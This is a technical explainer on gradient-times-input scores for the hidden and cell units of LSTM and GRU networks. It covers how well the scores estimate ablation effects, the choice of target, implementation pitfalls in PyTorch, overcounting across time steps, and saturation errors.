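# Gradient-times-input scores for the units of recurrent networks, and when their size shows what matters for behaviour

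## Recurrent units, gradients and ablation

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and carries its memory from one step to the next as a vector of numbers. Each number is the current activation of one unit. A unit's gradient-times-input score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of some output with respect to that activation, which is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. The score estimates how much the output would drop if the activation were set to zero.

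Ablation is a more direct way to find out which units matter. It involves overwriting a unit, running the network again and comparing the results, so the number of runs grows with the number of units. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained an LSTM (long short-term memory) network with 168 hidden units to tell positive from negative film reviews of up to 52 words. An LSTM keeps two memory vectors, so this one holds 336 numbers at every word and 17,472 over the longest review. Ablating each number in turn would take 17,472 runs, while a single backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, scores them all.

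Gradient scores can replace ablations only if they are reliable for single components, and Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, calls that reliability "largely untested". Ye tested transformers, which process a whole sequence in parallel and have no recurrent memory. The rank correlation between score and measured causal importance was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and 0.27 for sorting one. Direct tests on the memory units of recurrent networks are even rarer.

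### The LSTM and its relatives

The simple recurrent network has one memory vector, the hidden state h. In the notation of Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, it follows the rule

```
h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)
```

Here x_t is the input at step t (a word vector, say), W and U are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Another weight matrix turns h_t into the output. The network recomputes its whole state at every step, which makes it hard to keep a value unchanged over many steps.

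The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, for that purpose. Murdoch and colleagues write its equations as follows, where σ is the sigmoid function, which squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate:

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)        input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)        forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)        output gate
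g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)     candidate values
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t             cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal to set how much of it passes. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell value is kept at each step, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate value is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell value passes to the hidden state. A cell keeps its value almost unchanged for as long as its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. Because the cell adds new values to old ones, its value can grow well past 1, but the hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. With the same output gate, cell values of 3 and 6 give nearly the same hidden state, because tanh is almost flat in that range. This flatness, where a function's value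 is large and its gradient is close to zero, is called saturation.

Not every LSTM matches these equations exactly. According to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, the original version had no forget gate, and many later ones add "peephole" connections that feed the cell state to the gates. They compared eight variants over 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state before output. Both also affect the gradient of every cell unit.

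The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, simplifies the design. It has an update gate z and a reset gate r, and *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out its equations in full:

```
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ ĥ_t
ĥ_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b)
```

A GRU's new state is a mixture of its old state and a candidate ĥ_t, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. As *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) points out, a GRU has no separate memory cell and exposes its whole state at each step. It therefore has one set of units to score, while an LSTM has two.

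### Unrolling and the backward pass

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so we can draw it as a chain of copies, one per time step, each passing its state to the next. In this unrolled view, a network that has processed 52 words looks like a feedforward network 52 copies long. A unit appears in every copy, with a different activation each time, so each score belongs to a unit at a particular step.

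Many networks also stack recurrent layers, using the hidden state of the lower layer at step t as the input x_t of the layer above. A unit in the lower layer can therefore influence the output both through the layer above at step t and through its own layer at step t+1.

Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule to the unrolled network, starting at the output and working back to the first step. For a simple recurrent network with one layer and an output y, the gradient at step t is a sum:

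```
∂y/∂h_t = (direct effect of h_t on y) + ∂y/∂h_{t+1} · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t
```

The direct effect is the part of h_t's effect on y that does not pass through a later state. If y comes from the last step only, this term is zero at every earlier step, and an early unit gets its whole gradient through the second term. That gradient is a product with one factor per step. As Ghojogh and Ghodsi describe, over long spans the product vanishes if the factors are slightly below one and explodes if they are slightly above one. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves about half a per cent of the gradient after fifty steps. In an LSTM, the gradient is less prone to vanish along the cell state, where only the forget gate scales it from step to step.

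Training uses these gradients to adjust weights. Scoring leaves the weights unchanged and uses only the gradients with respect to the activations, but those gradients must be complete. Greff and colleagues note that the first LSTMs were trained with a truncated gradient, which was propagated back through the cell but not through the other recurrent connections. A score computed from such a gradient would miss any effect a unit has through the gates.

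### The score and where it came from

For a unit with activation a and a target quantity y, the gradient-times-input score is

```
score = a × ∂y/∂a
```

If a hidden unit's value is 0.8 and the gradient is 0.5, the score is 0.4, which means that setting the unit to zero would lower y by an estimated 0.4. A negative score means that y would rise. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, so it is exact when y depends linearly on the unit and can be wrong when it does not. For hidden units, the score is also called "gradient-times-activation" or "ActGrad". *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses the name "ActGrad" and warns that the score is noisy because it uses the gradient at a single point.

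The target quantity has to be a single number, because one backward pass yields the gradients of one number. A common choice is a logit, the raw value a network assigns to a possible answer before the softmax function turns these values into probabilities. The difference between two logits also works, as does an agent's estimate of its future reward. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, recommend using the value before the final softmax or sigmoid, because those functions are nearly flat when a prediction is highly confident, which makes the gradients small.

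People mostly know the score as a way to rate inputs, but a version for units inside a network came first. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* set out to trim unneeded units from small networks. It defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly took a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they approximated it using a derivative. They introduced a factor α that multiplies each unit's outgoing signal, with α = 1 for normal operation and α = 0 for removal, and took the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the unit's activation times the gradient of the error with respect to that activation.

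In one of Mozer and Smolensky's toy problems, the network needed only one of its four inputs. The measured relevance of that input was 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. Both values were near zero for the other three inputs. Mozer and Smolensky claimed only that the overall profile of the estimates agreed with that of the measured values. Their trimming procedure used only the order of the scores, and they described the magnitudes as an "untapped" source of information.

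In the other problem, the ranking of the units depended on the target quantity. A network with two hidden units had learned a rule and one exception to it. One unit handled the rule, which covered fifteen of the sixteen cases, and the other handled the exception. With a linear error as the target, the average scores were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, and the same activations and weights, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which puts the units in the wrong order. The gradient of a squared error shrinks as the output nears its correct value, and the network had fitted the fifteen ordinary cases best.

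Researchers began applying the score to inputs as work on explaining image and text classifiers grew. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, scored each word of a film review by the dot product of its word vector with the gradient, using one backward pass for all the words. Shrikumar and colleagues applied the product to pixels and found the resulting maps much clearer than maps of the gradient alone. They also cautioned that the gates of LSTMs and GRUs have near-zero gradients when saturated, even when their inputs matter a great deal. For recurrent networks, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared the word-level score with a slower method that replaces each word vector in turn with zeros and reruns the network. For a sequence of T words, the computation grows with T for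 the score and with T² for the reruns.

Meanwhile, researchers had again applied the score to units inside networks to decide what to trim. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used it to choose which of the 4,224 feature maps in an image network to delete. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces. They took the absolute value of the score because, after long training, the signed scores average about zero over the data, while their absolute size still differs between maps. This reason applies whenever the target is the training loss.

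### What an ablation replaces

Ablating a unit means replacing its value with another one. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the unit's value from a run on another input. When the experimenter chooses that input deliberately, the procedure is usually called activation patching. The ablation effect is the target quantity in the normal run minus the same quantity after the replacement.

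Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different answers for the same unit. If a unit's activation is 0.9 on every input, setting it to zero may do great damage, but mean ablation changes nothing because the mean is also 0.9. Mozer and Smolensky had noticed that such a unit does no more than a constant would. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. Zero ablation deletes both, and it can push a network into states it never otherwise enters. Mean and resample ablation also differ, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, because mean ablation averages the activations before running the network, whereas resample ablation runs the network with many different activations and averages the effects.

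Activation patching also lets the experimenter choose what information to swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, so any effect points to components that handle the landmark.

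Heimersheim and Nanda see no special meaning in an activation of zero. It has a little meaning in a recurrent network such as the LSTM of Murdoch and colleagues, where both state vectors start at zero, so zeroing a unit returns it to its value before the first word. But this doesn't make zero a typical value for the unit later in the text. The plain gradient-times-input score estimates the effect of zero ablation. To estimate the effect of replacing the activation with some other value, one multiplies the gradient by the difference between the actual and replacement values.

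In a recurrent network, one must also specify the time steps at which a unit is ablated. If one zeroes a cell at a single step, the LSTM can write a new value into it at the next. Holding the cell at zero throughout the sequence is a much stronger intervention, and a score computed at one step estimates only the effect of zeroing the cell at that step.

### Active, sensitive, contributing, needed

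Ablating a unit can change a logit without changing the network's behaviour. Behavioural importance means how much ablating a unit changes what the network does: which output it chooses, how often it is right, or whether an agent succeeds at its task. An invented example distinguishes this from three other properties that are often mistaken for it. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the logit for yes exceeds the logit for no. The difference between the two logits is a weighted sum of the activations of four hidden units at the last step, minus 2.3. With the activations below, the difference is 3.0, so the network answers "yes".

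| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Score | Difference with the unit at zero | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.9 | yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 4 | 3.6 | −0.6 | no |

Unit 1 is strongly active but does not affect this target. The output is very sensitive to unit 2, but the unit's activation is so close to zero that removing it hardly matters. Unit 3 contributes 1.6, over half the final difference, but the network gives the same answer without it. Unit 4 is the only unit whose removal changes the answer. Because the sum is linear, every score here equals the zero-ablation effect exactly. Even so, determining which of units 3 and 4 the answer needs requires knowing the margin of 3.0 as well as their scores.

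In real networks, a unit's activity can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, ablated filters one at a time in an image classifier and compared the drop in the top logit with several measures. The drop had a correlation of 0.07 with activation alone and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They warn that ablating one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient, which favours the second measure. The network was also not recurrent. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models, for features that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. Gradient-based predictions matched the sign of the real ablation effect far more often than predictions from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect information in the activations,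 whether or not the output uses it.

Whether a unit's contribution matters for behaviour is harder to check one unit at a time. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to remove 3.7 filters on average before the classifier changed its answer, even starting with those ranked highest by their own, more elaborate measure. Redundancy can also hide a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components joined like an OR gate, where either is enough to produce the output. Corrupting one leaves the output intact, so ablating them one at a time identifies neither. Some transformers contain backup components that become active when the main one fails and make up for roughly 70 per cent of its effect. In Ye's experiments, removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times the damage expected from the single ablations. A small effect from ablating one unit may therefore only mean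 that another unit can do the same work.

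## Computing the scores for hidden and cell states

Scoring an LSTM takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Deep-learning libraries record the operations of the forward pass in a graph and compute gradients by working back through it. The code therefore has to keep every h_t and c_t as a node in that graph and ask the library to retain its gradient. For a network with one layer, the procedure is:

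```
switch off dropout; leave the weights unchanged
h, c = zeros, zeros
for t = 1 ... T:
    i, f, o, g = gates(x_t, h)      # the LSTM equations
    c = f * c + i * g               # keep as c[t], retain its gradient
    h = o * tanh(c)                 # keep as h[t], retain its gradient
y = target(h[1], ..., h[T])         # a single number
run backward from y
for t = 1 ... T:
    score_h[t] = h[t] * gradient of y at h[t]
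    score_c[t] = c[t] * gradient of y at c[t]
aggregate over time steps and examples
```

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so leaving it on would make the scores vary from run to run. One can score a batch of examples together by adding up their targets before the backward pass. Each example still gets its own gradients, as long as the examples do not interact inside the network.

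The experimenter has to choose the target and the way of aggregating, and either choice can reorder the units.

### Choosing the target quantity

Consider a network with two possible answers, and let d be the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The probability p of the first answer is then σ(d). The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), and the slope of log p is 1 − p. A unit's score for either target is its score for d multiplied by the corresponding slope. If a unit contributes 2 to d, its scores are:

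| Probability of the answer | Score for the logit difference | Score for the log-probability | Score for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 0.999999 | 2 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

The unit does the same thing in every row, but two of its scores fall almost to zero once the network is confident. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the same factor p(1 − p) for a softmax over many classes, leaving aside the terms from the other logits. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability that rises from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. The logits have to change a great deal, but the log-probability rises by only 0.01. The paper recommends the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which rise by 9.2 here. With two answers, the log-odds equal d.

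When an example has two possible answers, the shrinkage multiplies every unit's score by the same factor, so the ranking of units within that example does not change. Averaging over examples can change the ranking. With log-probability as the target, an example at p = 0.5 weighs as much as fifty examples at p = 0.99, so the average mainly describes the inputs on which the network's prediction was uncertain. With more than two answers, the ranking can change even within one example, because the gradient also includes contributions from the other logits, weighted by their probabilities.

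Using a single logit as the target avoids the shrinkage, but the score can then include effects that don't change the output. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can alter each logit's gradient arbitrarily while leaving the softmax output and the loss unchanged. For example, a unit that adds 2 to every logit scores 2 for each of them but has no influence on the answer. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise describes models that are equivalent near a given input and have the same gradients after the softmax but very different ones before it. The difference between two logits cancels any term they share and does not shrink with confidence, so it is the safest target for explaining why the network preferred one answer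 to another.

Experiments with activation patching confirm that the choice of target affects which components stand out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched groups of five neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, a transformer, on a factual recall task. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the relative effect at the last token of the fact's subject was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by logit difference. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that make an answer less likely, because a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further.

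An agent's value estimate is another possible target. It usually comes from a linear layer with no softmax after it, so high confidence does not shrink its scores. But a unit can raise the predicted reward without favouring any action over the others. The logit of the chosen action minus that of the runner-up is a better target for finding the units that led to a choice of action.

### The backward recursion

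The cell state at step t affects the output by two routes: through the hidden state at the same step and through the next cell state. By the LSTM equations, the slope of the first route is o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh² c_t), and the slope of the second is f_{t+1}. Applying the chain rule to both gives

```
dy/dc_t = dy/dh_t ⊙ o_t ⊙ (1 − tanh² c_t)  +  dy/dc_{t+1} ⊙ f_{t+1}
```

At the last step there is no next cell state, so only the first term remains.

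The cell also influences the gates and the candidate values at the next step, but only by way of h_t, so that influence is already inside dy/dh_t. Writing δi, δf, δo and δg for the gradients of y with respect to the quantities inside the sigmoids and the tanh of the gate equations, the hidden state's gradient is

```
dy/dh_t = direct effect + V_iᵀ δi_{t+1} + V_fᵀ δf_{t+1} + V_oᵀ δo_{t+1} + V_gᵀ δg_{t+1}
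```

In a stacked network, the direct effect includes all of h_t's influence through the layer above at the same step. If the LSTM has peephole connections, the cell also affects the gates without going through h_t, so the full backward pass in Greff et al. adds three terms to dy/dc_t, one per gate.

The recursion also shows why a unit's h score and c score at the same step must not be added together. The whole of dy/dh_t appears inside dy/dc_t, so everything the cell does through the hidden state counts towards both scores. Take a single unit at the last step with c = 1, an output gate of 0.5 and an output y = 2h. The hidden state is 0.38, and its score is 0.76, which is the whole of y. The cell's score is 0.42, so the sum is 1.18. Setting the cell to zero also sets the hidden state to zero, and the two together can remove no more than 0.76. (The cell's score is below 0.76 because the tanh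 is already flattening at c = 1.)

To get a single score for all the memory that passes from step t to step t+1, one can add the full h score to a cell score that uses only the second term of the recursion, multiplying c_t by dy/dc_{t+1} ⊙ f_{t+1}. The two parts then cover separate routes, and their sum estimates the effect of erasing both vectors after the network has computed h_t. The full cell score instead estimates the effect of zeroing c_t before the network computes h_t. An ablation used to check the scores has to intervene at the matching point.

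### Implementation errors

Several common coding mistakes produce plausible but wrong scores. Many of them start with using a library's built-in LSTM layer. According to PyTorch's documentation, its LSTM layer returns the hidden state at every step only for the top layer, and returns the cell state only for the final step. Code that relies on these outputs cannot score earlier cell states.

The usual remedy is to write out the loop over time steps. NeuralHydrology's *CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for models that predict river flow from weather data, trains the network with the fast layer, copies the weights into a slower implementation that returns every state and gate, and checks that both versions make the same predictions. The tutorial turns gradient recording off because it only inspects activations, but computing scores requires leaving it on. The loop is also slower, by about ten times for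 a sequence of 1,000 steps according to one user in the PyTorch forum thread *How to retrieve hidden states for all time steps in LSTM*.

A less obvious error is to mistake the gradient along the direct path for the total gradient. In another forum thread, *Gradient of hidden state in LSTM*, a user ran four-step sequences through the ready-made layer, retained the gradient of its output and backpropagated from the hidden state at the second step. The gradient was 1 at the second step and 0 at all the others, even though the first state feeds into the second. The layer does not use the tensor it returns to compute later steps, so that tensor's gradient contains only each state's direct effect on the target. A reply recommended writing the loop over steps explicitly. The mistake is easy to notice when the target uses only the last step, because every earlier score is zero, but if the target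 averages the hidden states of all steps, the wrong gradients are nonzero everywhere and look plausible.

A hand-written loop has the same fault if the code stacks the states into one array after the loop and retains that array's gradient, which contains only the direct effects. A ready-made single-step cell can also give an incomplete gradient if it computes h_t and c_t in one fused operation. The returned c_t feeds the next step, but h_t does not depend on it in the recorded graph, so the retained gradient of c_t lacks the first term of the recursion. Writing out the equations, as in the pseudocode above, avoids this.

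Detached states are another source of error. To save memory on long sequences, training code often uses truncated backpropagation, which detaches the state at set intervals so that its values carry forward but gradients stop at the cut. Code posted in *Gradient of hidden state in TBPTT* detaches the state before every step. Unless the program then explicitly passes the gradient across each cut, the scores for units before a cut omit their effect on anything after it. Someone who reuses a training loop for scoring may wrongly conclude that the network's memory reaches back only to the last cut.

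Detaching only the hidden state is harder to notice, because gradients still flow back through the cell. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) does this deliberately at random steps during training. On a task of copying symbols after a delay of 300 steps, the method reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with about 82 per cent at best for the ordinary LSTM. In a score, detaching the hidden state leaves out the same part of the gradient as the truncation in the first LSTMs did. Kanuparthi and colleagues show that this part can be large, because the gradient terms through h grow with the recurrent weights and multiply from step to step. When the weights are large, these terms outweigh those along the cell path.

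A finite-difference check catches all of these errors. Greff and colleagues note that full gradients make this check possible for an LSTM. One adds a small amount, say 0.001, to one unit at one step, runs the rest of the sequence again and divides the change in y by 0.001. The result should closely match the retained gradient. For a cell unit, the addition must come before h_t is computed. Testing a few units at early steps is enough to expose a missing path, provided their true gradients are not close to zero.

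### Adding scores over time

Summing a cell's scores over time can overstate its effect, even when the score at each step is correct. Suppose a cell receives the value c at step 1 and its forget gate stays at 1, so that it holds c until step T. The output at step T is y = wc, where w is the readout weight. The gradient of y with respect to the cell is w at every step, so each score is wc. Each score is accurate, because zeroing the cell at any one step would remove wc from the output. But the scores sum to Twc, while keeping the cell at zero for the whole sequence also removes only wc. With c = 0.5, w = 2 and T = 52, the sum is 52 and the true effect is 1.

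Mozer and Smolensky's factor α helps explain the gap. Multiplying the cell by α at every step after it receives the value, including the first, gives a final value of α^T c. The slope of y with respect to α at α = 1 is Twc, the sum of the scores. But as α decreases from 1 to 0, y falls steeply at first and then levels off near zero, for a total drop of wc. A forget gate below 1 does not solve the problem. If the gate is constant at f, the cell's value is multiplied by f at each step and the gradient by 1/f, so their product stays the same and the sum still counts one stored value T times.

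To count it once, one can score what the cell newly receives at each step, i_t ⊙ g_t, and leave out what it carries over. The new write equals c_t − f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}. If the gates and candidate values stay fixed, the part subtracted at each step cancels what the previous step's score passed forward. Let r_t be the weight with which the output reads the cell at step t, and let the cell start at zero. Then

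```
Σ_t (i_t ⊙ g_t) ⊙ dy/dc_t  =  Σ_t r_t ⊙ c_t
```

In the example, the score is wc at the first step and zero at every later step, and the total is correct. When the output depends on the cell state through the tanh, the sum of the scores is only an estimate.

In code, fixing the gates and candidates means blocking the gradient wherever h_{t−1} enters the equations of the next step. Kanuparthi and colleagues block the gradient in the same place, but here it is blocked at every step. A cell that matters only because it keeps another cell's forget gate open will therefore score zero. The ordinary score at a single step needs the full gradient, so the gradient should be blocked only in this calculation.

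Other methods for explaining recurrent networks also separate the stored signal from the gates. In the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that Arras and colleagues call LRP-all, when a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the credit. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) assigns credit to words and phrases through the updates they make to the network's state. The LSTM's cell state fits this scheme directly, but the hidden state needs an approximation because of the output gate and the tanh.

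### Averaging over examples

A ranking of units usually averages their scores over many inputs, with or without their signs. The signed average measures a unit's net push towards the target, while the average of the absolute scores measures how strongly the unit pushes in either direction. For example, a unit that scores +2 on half the examples and −2 on the other half has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 2. A unit that always scores +0.5 ranks above it by signed average and below it by absolute average.

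The sign also depends on how the target is defined. If a unit is +1 for favourable film reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and feeds the target "positive minus negative" with weight 2, it scores +2 on favourable reviews and −2 on unfavourable ones. Its signed average over a balanced set is then zero, even though the classification may depend entirely on it. If the target is instead "correct answer minus wrong answer", the unit scores +2 every time. A signed average is therefore informative only when a positive score means the same thing on every example.

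Averaging absolute values has the opposite weakness, because a unit whose score fluctuates around zero for no useful reason still gets a positive average, which is large if the fluctuations are large. Taking absolute values before adding over time steps, rather than after, also prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Reporting the signed average, the absolute average and the share of examples with a positive score distinguishes a unit that contributes steadily in one direction from one whose score changes sign between examples.

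Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show how much the method of combining examples can matter in transformers. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, they looked for neurons that cause Gemma 4 language models to repeat themselves endlessly when listing facts. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability and added the signed products over all positions in the text. This sum does not overcount as the cell state's does, because within one forward pass a neuron at one position does not feed into the same neuron at a later position.

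In the 31-billion-parameter model, 13 of 64 test generations looped before any change. Removing only neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts left at least 9 loops. Adding the two prompts' scores and removing the top 1,000 neurons left 1 loop, and removing the top 1,000 from one prompt together with the top 100 from the other left none. Different prompts apparently led to loops through partly different neurons, so requiring a high rank on both would discard neurons that mattered for only one. These counts come from the prompts that guided the selection, so they overstate how well the edits would work elsewhere. The rankings also varied widely between different looping texts from the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 in this model and 0.06 in a smaller one. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore used the scores only to suggest candidates, which they tested by editing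 the model and generating full answers.

### A robot's ball-in-maze policy

For a unit that feeds a network's last linear layer, the gradient-times-input score is the unit's activation times its weight to the target output. *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers* (Lee, van Baar and colleagues, 2019) uses this to study a robot that tilts a circular maze to bring a ball to its centre. The network receives camera images and chooses among five actions: four tilts and doing nothing. An LSTM layer supplies its memory, and a linear layer turns the hidden state into one score per action. The target is the score of the chosen action, so its gradient with respect to a hidden unit, which the paper calls a channel, is the weight connecting that unit to the action.

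Lee and colleagues set negative scores to zero and divided each score by the sum of them all, which gave each channel's share of the total contribution. On a run with the real robot, fewer than 10 per cent of the channels accounted for half the total contribution at each time step. Some channels contributed only when the ball was in a particular small region, and others only when it was in a particular ring of the maze.

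With a linear output layer, each unclipped score equals the effect of zeroing the channel at that moment, but the shares are harder to interpret. If three channels contribute +6, +4 and −8, the action's score is 2. The first channel gets a share of 60 per cent, although its contribution is three times the action's score. The third channel's contribution is the largest in magnitude, but clipping sets it to zero. The target is a single action's score, so a channel that raises the scores of all five actions equally could rank near the top without affecting the choice. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the target would have removed such channels from the ranking.

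Lee and colleagues did not ablate the channels they had ranked, so the study does not show whether the robot needs the few that carry half the score. They also ran the network without passing on any hidden or cell state from earlier steps. The robot could still move the ball towards the inner rings, but it took longer to get the ball through the opening when the ball was one ring from the centre than when it was in the outer rings.

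## When a score matches the effect of removing a unit

Let f(u) be the target quantity when a unit takes the value u at one time step, with all earlier computation unchanged and all later computation redone. If the unit's value in the normal run is a, the effect of zeroing it is f(a) − f(0). The score, a·f′(a), estimates this effect from the slope of f at a, so it is inaccurate when the slope changes between a and zero.

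### The Taylor estimate and its error

Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error. Expanding f around a and evaluating the expansion at zero yields

```
f(0)         =  f(a)  −  a f'(a)  +  ½ a² f''(ξ)

f(a) − f(0)  =  a f'(a)  −  ½ a² f''(ξ)
  effect         score         error
```

Here f″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes, and ξ is some point between 0 and a. The score exceeds the effect by ½a²f″(ξ), so with the same curvature, a unit with twice the activation has four times the error. An equivalent form adds up the curvature along the way:

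```
score − effect  =  ∫₀ᵃ u f''(u) du
```

For a positive activation, the score is higher than the effect of removing the unit if the target rises more and more steeply as the activation grows, and lower if the target levels off.

The score is exact when f is a straight line between 0 and a. The line need not pass through the origin, and curvature outside that range doesn't matter. Upward and downward curvature within the range can also cancel, but only by coincidence. If the target is a linear readout of an LSTM's last hidden state, every hidden unit at the last step meets the straight-line condition, as the channels of the ball-in-maze robot did. A cell unit at the last step does not, because its value passes through a tanh. Hidden units at earlier steps affect the output through the gates and candidate values of the next step, which are all curved functions. Their scores are therefore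 approximations, and they work best when the unit shifts the sums inside those functions only slightly. Using a probability as the target adds the curve of the softmax or sigmoid in every case.

Even when each score equals the effect of removing that unit alone, the scores of several units, or of a whole layer, may not add up to the effect of removing them together. If y = ab and both units are 1, each score is 1, and zeroing either unit lowers y by 1. The scores sum to 2, but zeroing both units also lowers y by only 1.

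### Replacing the activation with something other than zero

If the ablation replaces a with another value r, the estimate uses the distance to r instead of the distance to zero:

```
f(a) − f(r)  ≈  (a − r) f'(a)        score − effect  =  ½ (a − r)² f''(ξ)
```

The replacement value r is often called the baseline. For mean ablation, it is the unit's average ā over a dataset. The plain score then splits into two parts:

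```
a f'(a)  =  (a − ā) f'(a)  +  ā f'(a)
```

The part of the score with (a − ā) estimates the effect of mean ablation. The remainder comes from the unit's average level, which acts as a fixed bias in the layers that read it. A unit that is 0.9 on every input, with a gradient of 4, scores 3.6, all of it from this remainder. That may be the highest score in the layer, yet mean ablation of the unit changes nothing. Whether the unit counts as important depends on whether we want to know what the network needs in order to run or what makes its output differ between inputs.

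In a recurrent network, the average can also cover different sets of activations. If a hidden unit counts words, it has the same value at the tenth word of every review, so replacing that value with the average for the tenth word does nothing. Replacing it with the average over all positions gives the network a word count typical of the middle of a review, which may change the output a lot. The two baselines give different scores for the same activation and gradient.

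Averaging the signed estimate for resample ablation over many other inputs gives (a − ā)f′(a), which is also the estimate for mean ablation. The true effects of the two ablations can still differ. Suppose a unit adds the square of its value to the output, its value on this input is 1, and its values on other inputs are 1 and −1 equally often. The linear estimate is 2 for both ablations. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0 and lowers the output by 1, while resample ablation sets it to 1 or −1 and never changes the output.

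When r comes from one chosen contrasting input, the estimate is called attribution patching. In an example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each activation takes a separate forward pass, but attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

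### Saturated cells and gates

At the last step of an LSTM with a linear readout, zeroing a cell unit also zeroes its hidden unit, so the two ablations have the same effect. The two scores differ, however. With readout weight w and output gate o,

```
effect of zeroing either  =  w o tanh(c)
score of h                =  w o tanh(c)
score of c                =  w o c (1 − tanh² c)

score of c / effect       =  2c / sinh(2c)
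```

The hidden unit's score equals the effect of removing it. The cell's score is smaller than the effect of removing the cell. It equals that effect multiplied by 2c/sinh(2c), where c is the cell's value and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. This factor is 0.85 at c = 0.5, 0.55 at c = 1, 0.15 at c = 2 and 0.03 at c = 3, and it is the same for negative values of c.

The ratio between a cell's score and the effect of removing it depends on the cell's value, so ranking cells by score can reverse their order. With w and o both equal to 1, a cell at 0.5 scores 0.39 and a cell at 3 scores 0.03, yet zeroing the second removes more than twice as much from the output. The score peaks at c ≈ 0.77 and then shrinks as c increases, while the effect keeps growing. Cells that accumulate evidence over many steps are the most likely to reach values of 2 or 3, so a ranking by cell score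 can put them near the bottom. At the last step, using the hidden unit's score instead easily avoids this problem.

This shortcut is not available at earlier steps, because a unit may act by holding a gate open. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 0.8 and feeds a forget gate with weight 7.5, which adds 6 to the sum inside the sigmoid. If the sum is 5 with the unit included, the gate is at 0.993, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Multiplying the slope by 6 predicts that removing the unit will lower the gate by 0.04, but removing it lowers the sum to −1 and the gate to 0.27, a drop of 0.72. If the cell behind this gate holds a value that the answer depends on, the score misses about 94 per cent of the unit's effect.

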